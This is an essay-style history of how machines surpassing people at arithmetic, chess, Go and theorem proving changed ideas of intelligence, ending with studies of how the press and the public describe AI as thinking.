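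The separation of calculating skill from mathematical ability was therefore partly a discovery that did not depend on any machine. But Daston notes that it featured prominently in books on calculating machines, which also contained a much worse argument for it, that if calculation was mechanical, the minds that excelled at it must be mechanical too. This confuses the problem with the procedure used to solve it. Machines of the time usually multiplied by repeated addition, but one, the Seguin, treated numbers as sums of powers of ten. The same product could be reached in different ways, so a machine's getting it right showed nothing about how Inaudi did.

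### Mindless calculation rather than thinking machines

Before calculating machines became reliable, many people held three beliefs that could not all be true once they did:

- Calculating requires intelligence.
- Some machines calculate.
- No machine is intelligent.

Once it became hard to deny that machines could calculate, people had to give up either the belief that calculation requires intelligence or the belief that machines cannot think. Daston finds that they gave up the first, concluding that at least some calculation was mindless. The spread of calculating machines made human calculators seem more mechanical without making the machines seem more intelligent.

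The historian Matthew Jones, whom Daston cites, found much the same for the eighteenth century. Although materialist philosophers such as La Mettrie were interested in the idea that matter could think, calculating machines rarely inspired ideas of machine intelligence. Automata, which moved like living things, did. Together, these findings suggest that people were more certain that machines lack minds than that calculation requires one. Babbage was a partial exception, since his work on calculation led him towards a general science of machine intelligence.

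Giving up the first belief was reasonable if "intelligence" meant insight, because the method of differences shows that a worker can produce a correct table without understanding it. But "mindless" also wrongly suggested that the work took no mental effort. A 1931 study of accounting-machine operators on the French railways counted sixteen steps in each calculation and found that their attention had to be "continuous and concentrated". The head of accounting at one railway company thought that anyone could punch at most 300 cards of 45 columns in a six-and-a-half-hour working day, and only for fourteen consecutive days a month.

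Psychologists of the time thought forcing oneself to attend to a boring task was the highest expression of consciousness. By that standard, the women at the machines were using their minds to the full. Their employers still considered the work routine and paid them accordingly. The reclassification thus reflected how scarce and respected a skill was more than how much mental effort it took.

### Arithmetic in intelligence tests

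Machines may have played a more direct part in the twentieth century. According to the psychologist Robert Sternberg, writing in 1984, John Horn remarked in 1979 that calculating machines had led psychologists to give calculation less weight in intelligence tests (cited in Kabbach, 2025, *Normality and the Turing Test*).

Gigerenzer and Goldstein date the change much earlier. They write that calculation was absent from both the first intelligence test, which Binet and Théodore Simon published in 1905, and the American version of 1916, because de Prony and Babbage had separated calculation from intelligence. This claim is too strong for the 1916 test, which asked nine-year-olds to work out change and fourteen-year-olds to solve short arithmetic problems. The omission from the 1905 test also has a simpler explanation. Binet and Simon wanted to measure intelligence apart from schooling, and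 children learn arithmetic at school.

Intelligence tests still included calculation in the late 1930s, at least twenty years after calculating machines had become standard equipment in insurance offices and railway administrations. In 1938 L. L. Thurstone published his tests of "primary mental abilities", which used quick sums to measure skill with numbers. He treated this skill as a separate ability alongside others such as reasoning and memory. David Wechsler's widely used test for adults has included mental arithmetic since 1939.

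The pocket calculator fits Horn's remark better. According to *Automaticity in Computation and Student Success in Introductory Physical Science Courses* (2016), companies began selling handheld calculators in 1970, and basic ones cost less than 10 dollars by 1976, three years before Horn wrote. American schools adopted them later. The country's main association of mathematics teachers called for wider use of calculators in 1980, but in 1986 only 26 per cent of high school students had access to them in mathematics classes. By 1996 nearly 60 per cent of thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds said they used one in class every day.

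The dates make Horn's explanation plausible but don't confirm it, and they don't show why testers would have changed their minds. Testers might have reclassified calculation, deciding that it was never a sign of intelligence. Or they might have still considered it a sign of intelligence but thought the skill mattered less once a cheap device could replace it. A school might stop teaching long division for that second reason, while its teachers still admire a child who can do it in their head.

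### From calculation to computation

Gigerenzer and Goldstein divide this history into three phases. In the first, people equated calculation with intelligence and saw brilliant arithmetic as the mark of a genius. In the second, they saw calculation as mechanical and mindless, the opposite of intelligence. The third began in the 1950s, when Simon and Newell described thinking as symbol processing and psychologists again equated calculation with intelligence.

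The phases describe prevailing opinion well, though Pascal and Hobbes had already disagreed along much the same lines in the seventeenth century. The third phase revived only part of the first. In the eighteenth century, "calculation" was both a skill that some people had more of than others and a description of how all thinking works, and only the second meaning came back. Simon thought that computation explained how chess players and managers reach decisions, but people did not go back to treating quick arithmetic in children as a sign of future genius.

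Calculating machines did little to revive the second meaning, since Simon and Newell based their model on computers that handled symbols. Daston argues that the older machines had even made it harder to imagine intelligence as a form of calculation, because they made calculation seem unintelligent.

Turing's imitation game dates from the start of the third phase but still relies on the second, since a machine that adds too quickly and too well would give itself away. A person pretending to be a computer would be just as easy to detect. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that an interrogator could ask for the square root of 365,364,363. A computer could reply at once that it is about 19,114.5, whereas even Gauss would have needed some time.

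## Chess, Go and mathematical proof after machines surpassed people

By the 1950s educated people no longer saw quick arithmetic as a sign of genius, but many still saw skill at chess as one. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had already written the Logic Theorist, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence". They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". When a machine beat the world champion in 1997, a common response was that chess had never been central to human thought.

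### How chess came to look like calculation

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, and each of those allows about 35 replies. Counting each player's moves separately, that makes 1,225 positions after two moves, 42,875 after three and about 1.5 million after four. The program scores each position at the end of its search, for instance by comparing the pieces left on each side, and works backwards. On its own turn it picks the move with the highest score, and on the opponent's turn it assumes the opponent will pick the lowest.

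The program can skip most of these positions. Suppose it has found that a pawn move leads to an even game, with a score of 0. It then considers a bishop move, and the first reply it examines wins the bishop, for a score of −3. It can drop the bishop move at once, because that reply already makes it worse than the pawn move. If the program always examined the best moves first, this shortcut would reduce 1,500,625 positions to 2,449, so it could look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

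Newell, Shaw and Simon expected that chess had so many positions that any good program would have to be selective, as human players are. Their own program set goals, such as keeping the king safe and controlling the centre, and considered only moves that served them. Their remark about the core of intellect makes most sense given that expectation, since a machine that had to choose what to think about would share something with people. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997 mostly by searching faster, although grandmasters had also helped tune how it scored positions.

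The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times*: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought it was possible to play chess without deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. A year later the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the aeroplane to make the opposite point. Denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess, he argued, is like denying that an aeroplane flies. The two men agreed about what the machine did but disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to a result or to one way of reaching it.

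Kasparov's opinion also changed. During the 1997 match he found some of Deep Blue's play so human that he suspected a grandmaster had intervened. In 2010 he wrote that the machine was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao treat the episode as typical. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), they write that skill at chess seemed a good measure of intelligence until programs "mindlessly" outplayed the masters, after which people largely abandoned the test.

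Part of this reclassification was justified. Deep Blue showed that a system can win at chess without general intelligence, so Hofstadter was right to give up his guess. But it showed nothing about how Kasparov played. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that grandmasters consider about as many moves as strong amateurs, but better ones. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed that a master can rebuild a position from a real game after seeing it for five seconds, but does little better than a beginner when the pieces are placed at random. Human chess depended heavily on recognising patterns, and it still did after 1997. People who said that chess had turned out to be calculation were confusing the problem with one procedure for solving it, as people had done with arithmetic.

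AlphaZero, a later program, gives a rough test of how much a machine's method mattered to people. The AI company DeepMind introduced it in 2017, and it learned chess by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many. If people thought less of chess because Deep Blue had won by brute calculation, AlphaZero gave them a reason to reconsider, but few did. They seem to have thought less of it because a machine could play, whatever its method. This evidence is weak, though, because by 2017 a machine's victory at chess was no longer news.

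### Move 37

Go is harder to search than chess. Players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, and a typical position allows about 250 moves, so looking four moves ahead gives about 3.9 billion positions. Counting stones is also a poor guide to who is winning. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to deal with both difficulties. One network learned from 30 million positions in strong amateurs' games to predict which move a person would play, which narrowed the search to a few promising moves. Another, which was trained on games AlphaGo played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a position.

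In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, although players had learned to prefer the third or fourth. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times, but its search rated the move highly anyway. Lee took more than twelve minutes to answer. In a documentary about the match, he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," and explained that he had thought of it as a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move.

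When a machine succeeded at chess, Hofstadter decided that chess did not require thought, but when one succeeded at Go, Lee called the machine creative. People therefore do not always respond by reclassifying the game, even when it matters a great deal to them.

Go players also changed how they played. Minkyu Shin, Thomas Griffiths and two colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a program stronger than any person to estimate the player's chance of winning and compare it with the chance after the program's preferred move. The smaller the difference, the better the decision. Professionals made clearly better decisions after programs surpassed them. They also more often made moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these novel moves were better than those of earlier decades.

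A program rated the moves, so players who copied programs would have scored well. This hardly weakens the finding that play improved, because a program that beats every professional is the best available standard for judging a Go move. It matters more for the finding about novelty, because a move that is new to the records of human games may be one the player learned from a program. The study is therefore good evidence that machines have made people better at Go, but weaker evidence that they have made people think more originally.

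Comparison with machines showed that some of the principles Go players gave up had come from human teaching rather than from the game itself. For generations, teachers had advised against invading the corner early at the point where the two third lines cross, because it seemed to give the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. Programs often played this move, and professionals adopted it. The programs' strength also discouraged some players. When Lee retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best human player, there was an opponent he could not defeat.

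Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere went further in 2025, by trying to extract ideas from AlphaZero that chess players did not already have. Inside the network, each position corresponds to a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it rejected, and looked for a second list of numbers, v, with few entries other than zero, such that

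v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

all the way along the two lines. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so v picks out something that the chosen line has more of. Schut and colleagues called each such v a concept. They kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and dropped those that fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

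Four leading grandmasters then looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better the second time. Some of the gain may have come from practice alone, and four players are too few for a firm conclusion. But nobody had put these concepts into words, so the grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common. If the result holds up, people can learn ways of thinking that no person taught them.

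### A proof that no reader could check

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) records a joke the computer scientist Christian Szegedy made in 2020, that since computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should surpass them at proving theorems by 2030. The forecast rested on two data points and proved too cautious. Mathematicians had been arguing about machine proofs long before computers surpassed people at either game.

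In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved with a computer that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They started by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest one. If that map had a region with only three neighbours, one could remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for the region. So the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain such a region.

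Appel and Haken extended this argument to well over a thousand larger arrangements of regions. They proved, largely by hand, that every map must contain at least one arrangement from their list. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours showing that none of them could occur in the smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that if mathematicians accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, they would have to change what they meant by "proof". He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius named Simon, who proves many results but later justifies some only by saying that he has checked them. After his death, papers give "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was similar. Nobody could read the whole four-colour proof, so belief in it depended partly on experience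 of how reliable computers are, as belief in a scientific result depends on experience of instruments.

Mathematicians did accept the theorem, which Klowden and Tao attribute to new ways of building confidence, such as publishing code that others could run and isolating the computer's part in clearly stated lemmas. They think this moved the standard of proof some way towards that of the natural sciences. In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof of the whole theorem, starting from a simpler version of the argument that four other mathematicians had published in 1997. A program checked both the human reasoning and the computer's cases.

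### What a formal proof certifies

A formal proof is a proof written out in full in a logical language, so that a program can check each step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes the check as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Suppose we want to prove that 2 + 2 = 4. We define 1 as the number after 0, 2 as the number after 1, and so on, and we define addition by two rules. Adding 0 to a number leaves it the same, and adding the number after m gives the number after the result of adding m. Then:

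- 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, by the second rule.
- 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0, by the second rule again.
- 2 + 0 is 2, by the first rule, so 2 + 1 is 3 and 2 + 2 is 4.

A proof checker only has to confirm that each line applies a rule correctly, without understanding what numbers are. Lean, the most popular system of this kind, works the same way with more powerful rules. Its users have built a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

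Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, explained the limits of such checks in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. One danger is that the program proves the wrong statement. He gives a line of Lean that appears to express Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Klowden and Tao point out that a program that made this mistake could produce a formally correct proof that Fermat was wrong.

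Longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof, by many mathematicians, fills thousands of pages. To know that Axiom's program proved the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have read them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that the program had managed to prove it.

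### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, an infinite sum that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, states it as the claim that all the function's non-trivial zeros, the inputs other than an already understood family at which it equals zero, lie on a single line. Its importance comes from what the zeros reveal about primes. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than

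√x · ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate gives 78,628, an error of 130. The formula guarantees an error below 550. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that, like Schoenfeld's, began by assuming the hypothesis.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works for Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had worked through four questions that Buzzard had posed eight days earlier:

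- Is the statement right? The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile, so that Lean accepts all of it? Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same result.
- Does the code prove that statement and no other? Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- Could a bug in Lean have let an error through? Several other checkers, some by outside programmers, accepted the proof too. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

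People can believe the result without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, because many others have checked the proof with different programs. Tymoczko's comparison with "Simon says" therefore fits this proof less well than it fitted Appel and Haken's. The other half of his complaint, that nobody can take in the argument, fits much better. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. A few days after the announcement, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

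Accounts of the event differ on who proved the theorem. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), credited a person with AI's help. Alpöge wrote that he had been "working with Claude", which "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Torres, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, Dehaye (2026) describes his shock at finding that it used many of the ideas he had worked on some fifteen years before. Nobody seems to have described the proof as alien, the word people used for AlphaGo's moves.

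People began at once to shorten, explain and extend the proof. Volunteers trimmed a fifth of the code, and on 25 November a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, replaced the proof with a version of about 478,000 lines. Most of the original 17 million lines had not been necessary to the argument. By 30 November, McBurnett put the length at about 300,000 lines. By then Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, had published a 265-page explanation that three AI systems wrote under his direction, and Axiom had extended the method to a wider family of problems, assuming that three published theorems are correct. Buzzard's remark was accurate when he made it, but it was out of date by the end of November.

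### Three answers to a proof without a reader

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. Someone who followed a proof grasped the ideas that make the theorem true and could pass them on. Readers also did not have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because in principle they could check the proof themselves. Formal proofs had seemed the ideal because they leave nothing unstated. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from proofs and adopt a different ideal.

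Tao reached a similar position in a July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, about four months before the Riemann proof. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) sets aside how capable the machines are and asks what mathematicians want. His first answer is to solve as many open problems as possible. That goal rewards wrong solutions, so he adds that someone must verify them. A verified proof may be incomprehensible, so someone must also explain it clearly. The community must then absorb it, and finally it must enter the textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

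People used to reach these goals together, because whoever solved a hard problem usually had to develop ideas worth teaching. Solving problems could therefore serve as a measure of progress on the other goals. Tao thinks AI breaks this link, so mathematicians will soon have more correct proofs than they can understand. He wants them to give less credit for finding a proof first and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking proofs. His rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear expert talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can explain "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

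Clear writing alone would not satisfy Terence Tao, who says he learned a great deal by struggling through the mathematician Jean Bourgain's difficult papers. An author's apologies, clumsy passages and unusually careful lemmas show readers where the difficulty lies, whereas an AI-written text may make routine and hard steps read equally smoothly.

Hadari and Koberda (2026) give a third answer in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. They ask readers to imagine two papers with the same theorems and arguments, one written by a mathematician without AI and the other generated by a machine. They argue that the difference matters because a paper used to give the community new knowledge and also serve as evidence that its author understood something. The machine's paper may do the first perfectly without doing the second. On this account, people can no longer infer from a proof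 that someone thought it through.

### Did mathematicians change the rules?

In 1994 the American geometer William Thurston wrote, in an essay that Tao quotes, that mathematicians are not trying to fill an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Their measure of success, in his view, is whether people come to think more clearly about mathematics. The essay's date counts against the simplest version of the sceptical view that the emphasis on understanding is another retreat, in which mathematicians prized proofs until machines could find them and then decided that understanding was what mattered.

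Thurston applied this view to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought the controversy over it had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth and instead showed that people wanted to understand why it was true. He was replying to a proposal about speculative work in mathematics and had no need to defend the subject against machines. Five years later the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined a device, PYTHIAGORA, that could settle any mathematical question on request. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recounts Rav's argument that a proof contains methods, distinctions and connections to other problems, so being told whether a theorem is true would not replace it.

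Mathematicians had long valued explanation, but that did not decide who got the rewards. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, and nothing for the best explanation of one. Tao admits that only the first of his five stages was ever an explicit goal of the profession, and that the others carry less prestige. In 2026 mathematicians proposed to promote a standard they had praised but under-rewarded for decades, and they did so because of the machines. The status of arithmetic as a skill had also changed more than people's knowledge of what it involved.

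Another way to check whether a standard was chosen only to fit a machine's result is to apply it to human work. If a theorem counted as proved only when a reader had grasped the whole argument, the classification of finite simple groups would have counted as unproved for decades, since hardly anyone could have read all of it. Mathematicians accepted it anyway, along with the four-colour theorem. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis and no one had grasped the whole argument, calling the hypothesis unproved would therefore change the rules, but saying that the proof had so far taught mathematicians less than proofs usually do would not.

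Two documents released on 20 November show why the difference matters. One was Alpöge's code, and the other was a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. People could read and share Masullo's proof, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their software agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument rested on one step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it did not prove the hypothesis. Alpöge's code did, although at first it was neither intelligible nor shareable.

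Machines may also come to meet the standard. Any proof that people learn to follow can satisfy De Toffoli and Duede's requirement, even if a machine found it, so their verdict of an "empty triumph" could stop applying as explanations improve. AI systems under human direction already do much of the explaining. Tao calls their exposition a mixed success so far but predicts that it will get considerably better. If it does, his proposal to reward digestion will protect human mathematicians only where people themselves have to understand the mathematics.

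### Chess as a precedent

Klowden and Tao reject three extreme responses to the possibility that AI will come to match experts in every practical respect. The first is to treat mathematics as the manipulation of symbols by rules, so that it makes no difference who does it. This doesn't help people decide which problems are worth pursuing or why a student should take up the subject. The second is to reserve a special status for human intellect, whatever machines achieve. They compare this with a "god of the gaps", since the list of things that only people can do keeps getting shorter. The third is to conclude that human thought no longer matters and that people should hand it over to machines, at the risk of losing the ability even to monitor them.

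Klowden and Tao prefer what they call a Copernican view. Astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe and later learned that it is one planet among many. People still cared more about the Earth than about Mars, and the discovery gave them no reason to stop. Klowden and Tao suggest that human and artificial intelligence likewise belong to the same category, differ in many ways, and need not compete to be at the centre. They add that the perspective of another kind of intelligence could teach people about their own minds, much as Go players learned from the programs which of their rules were habits.

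The comparison assumes that machines count as planets at all, which defenders of a special human status deny. It also makes machines seem more separate from people than they are. Tao notes that AI systems learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries refining, so a colony might be a better image than another planet. The view does have the advantage over the positions it replaces that it would not need revising after the next proof. Klowden and Tao's remark earlier in 2026 that deep conjectures were beyond a completely autonomous AI is open to such revision, and the year's results have cast doubt on it.

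Chess is the main evidence offered that people can live with stronger machines. No grandmaster has beaten the best programs for decades, yet the game is thriving, and players use the programs to train and to test old theories. But chess differs from mathematics because its spectators want to see what people can do, and its organisers can forbid players to consult a computer. A theorem is equally true whoever proves it, and no rule can make mathematicians forget a result that a machine has found.

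Thurston's essay contains a closer precedent. In the 1970s he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He proved so many theorems so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the field, and some advised their students to avoid it because they thought he would leave nothing to prove. Thurston did not think he had exhausted the subject. He partly blamed how he wrote, which gave people the results without the understanding they needed to join in. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how to think about them, and many others proved theorems there while he proved fewer himself.

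## What people now say about machines, and how it changes their view of humans

Chess players, Go players and mathematicians all had to respond to machines that outdid them at their own work. Turing predicted that educated people in general would come to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Newspapers and opinion polls now offer some evidence about this, but it is mixed. Journalists seldom describe AI in mental terms, yet more than half of the Americans in one recent poll said that AI thinks at least as well as the average person.

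### How journalists write about AI

In 2025 Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz, Matthew Baker and Jordan Smith published a study of how often news writers apply mental verbs to AI. They searched News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, for "AI" and "ChatGPT" alongside verbs such as "needs", "learns", "means", "understands" and "knows". The most common pairing with "AI" was "needs", which occurred 661 times, or about once in every 30 million words. The most common with "ChatGPT" was "knows", which occurred only 32 times.

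Aune and Mackiewicz had assumed that humanising language about AI would be widespread, but the result was "the exact opposite of what I was expecting," Aune said (Draisey, 2026, *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*). Words that could suggest a mind were also less humanising in context. "AI needs a lot of data" no more implies a mind than "the car needs petrol" does, and engineers ordinarily use "learns" to mean that a model is adjusted to its data. Mackiewicz therefore doubts that strict rules about which verbs to use for AI would help.

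Verbs like "needs" and "means" are a weak test of a forecast about "thinking". News writers also have editors and style guides, unlike people on social media. Aune has heard students call ChatGPT "he". The study is good evidence about edited prose but weak evidence about conversation.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) covers 1,631 articles mainly about language models, selected from 18,032 English-language articles on AI that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024. A program found the 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject, and human readers classified them. In 45.5 per cent of the articles, the writer presented the model as an agent, meaning something that acts. Only 8.8 per cent, about 144 articles, used mental terms, and none attributed emotions to a model. The gap is unsurprising, since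 a journalist can write that ChatGPT passed an exam without implying that it has a mind, just as one can write that a storm destroyed a bridge.

Some of the mental language was hostile, such as when writers called chatbots "bullshitters". Its frequency varied between outlets but not between regions of the world. The *New York Times* and Singapore's *Straits Times* were among the heavier users.

Turing's phrase about contradiction gives a reason to look at denials too. In 6.19 per cent of the 2,188 sentences, the writer denied that the model was an agent. That is about 135 sentences, close to the number of articles that used mental terms, though the comparison is rough because sentences and articles are different units. Even so, it suggests that in the press of those years, anyone who wrote of a machine thinking could still expect someone to object.

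### "Thinking" as a product name

AI companies have put the word "thinking" in the names of their products and features. In 2025 OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 Thinking, Anthropic gave Claude an "extended thinking" mode, and Google offered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The industry generally calls such systems "reasoning models", and they came to dominate the market for the most advanced systems that year, according to *A Human-written Preface* (radicallyinformed, 2025).

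*We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that words like "think", "understand" and "chain of thought" mislead the public. It calls them "wishful mnemonics", a phrase Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for the habit of naming part of a program after what its programmer hopes it does. McDermott later defended the claim that Deep Blue thinks about chess.

These labels make ordinary speech harder to interpret. A person who selects a mode marked "Thinking" and then says the chatbot is thinking may only be repeating the label. The articles Nguyen and Wischnewski studied end in 2024, before most of these labels appeared, so their counts avoid the problem but may already be out of date.

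Interviews show that the words people use about machines can still influence what they believe. *Where Information Comes From*, by CNTI, a centre that studies news and technology, observed regular chatbot users in the United States and India as they worked. Many talked about what a chatbot "knows", "understands" or "thinks". For some this was clearly shorthand. Others assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they took its answers to match those pages and seldom checked. The participants were a varied group rather than a representative one, so the study does not estimate how common the mistake is.

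People who use these words don't necessarily have a particular process in mind. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes a survey that asked what AI does when it responds to a question. Forty-five per cent chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21 per cent thought it follows a script, and 28 per cent chose the intended answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned.

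### What the polls asked

Turing dismissed a Gallup poll as a way to settle whether machines can think, but a poll is a reasonable way to check a forecast about what people say and believe. Two American polls in 2026 used wording close to his. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,604 adults between 29 May and 1 June, and YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* gives results for 1,110 adults in mid-July.

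| Poll | Comparison | AI better | About the same | AI worse | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, June | AI's present ability to "think and reason", against humans | 17% | 21% | 43% | 19% |
| YouGov, July | AI's present ability to think, against the average person | 33% | 25% | 29% | 13% |

The share of people who put AI ahead almost doubled in seven weeks. Each poll's sampling error of about four points is too small to explain that, and so many people are unlikely to have changed their minds so quickly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI was worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven points for driving a car and five for medical advice, while the share who thought it was better hardly changed. The change in wording is a more likely cause of the jump. The July pollsters left out "reason" and replaced "humans", which may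 make people think of Einstein, with "the average person".

Neither question offered the answer that AI doesn't think at all. People who hold that view had to choose "worse" or "don't know", so the polls don't show how many of them there are. The 58 per cent who said in July that AI thinks at least as well as the average person accepted that the comparison makes sense. Pollsters could also ask a national sample the question without explaining what it might mean for a machine to think, which would have been difficult in 1950.

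Respondents sometimes used "thinks better" to express dislike as well as to judge ability. They put AI four points ahead of the average person, but 13 points ahead of Democrats and 15 ahead of Republicans, with supporters of each party marking down the other. Of the 14 individuals in the poll, who included politicians, celebrities and the respondents themselves, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson came out ahead of AI. An earlier survey, *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), similarly found that 49 per cent of Americans who used language models thought the models were smarter than themselves.

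People distinguished more between kinds of thinking. In July, 44 per cent rated AI better than humans at questions of fact and 18 per cent rated it worse. They were almost evenly split on complex reasoning, at 33 per cent to 28. On creativity, 37 per cent rated AI worse than humans and 25 per cent rated it better.

They were more reluctant to credit machines with feeling. In the June poll, 83 per cent agreed with a statement that AI "does not feel joy or pain" and does not know from within what love or friendship mean, and 7 per cent disagreed. In a 2024 University of Waterloo survey, two-thirds of respondents thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. This does not necessarily contradict the June poll, because a person who faintly suspects that ChatGPT is conscious can choose "some degree" and still agree that it does not feel joy.

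Ratings on a common scale help to reconcile these answers. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) asked 529 people to rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below adults. For experience, the capacity to feel, they rated it below everything except robots. Public opinion has therefore moved some way towards Turing's forecast about thinking, about 25 years later than he expected, but most people still deny that machines feel. The experiments on how machines affect people's view of humans also centre on this division between thinking and feeling.

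### The AI effect

Around the time of AlphaGo's victories, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, at Stanford, noticed that people who discussed such milestones often turned to what the machines still couldn't do. They suspected that AI threatened people's sense of being special, and that people responded by changing their criteria for being human. To test this they drew up 20 traits, which Simmons (2023) lists in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*:

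- Shared with AI: language, logic, communication, calculation, memory, following rules, predicting the future, recognising faces, and sensing temperature and sound.
- Distinctive of humans: love, happiness, desires, beliefs, relationships, culture, morality, spirituality, a personality and a sense of humour.

Two hundred people first rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared traits. About 800 others then read an article, either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or a piece about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings than those who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin named this the AI effect. (Computer scientists had already used the phrase for the way people stop calling a program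 intelligent once it works.)

They published five studies in 2023, with 5,111 participants in all. The later ones addressed other explanations, such as that any humanlike object would have the same influence, or that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. In one of them, simply mentioning that AI was advancing raised the ratings.

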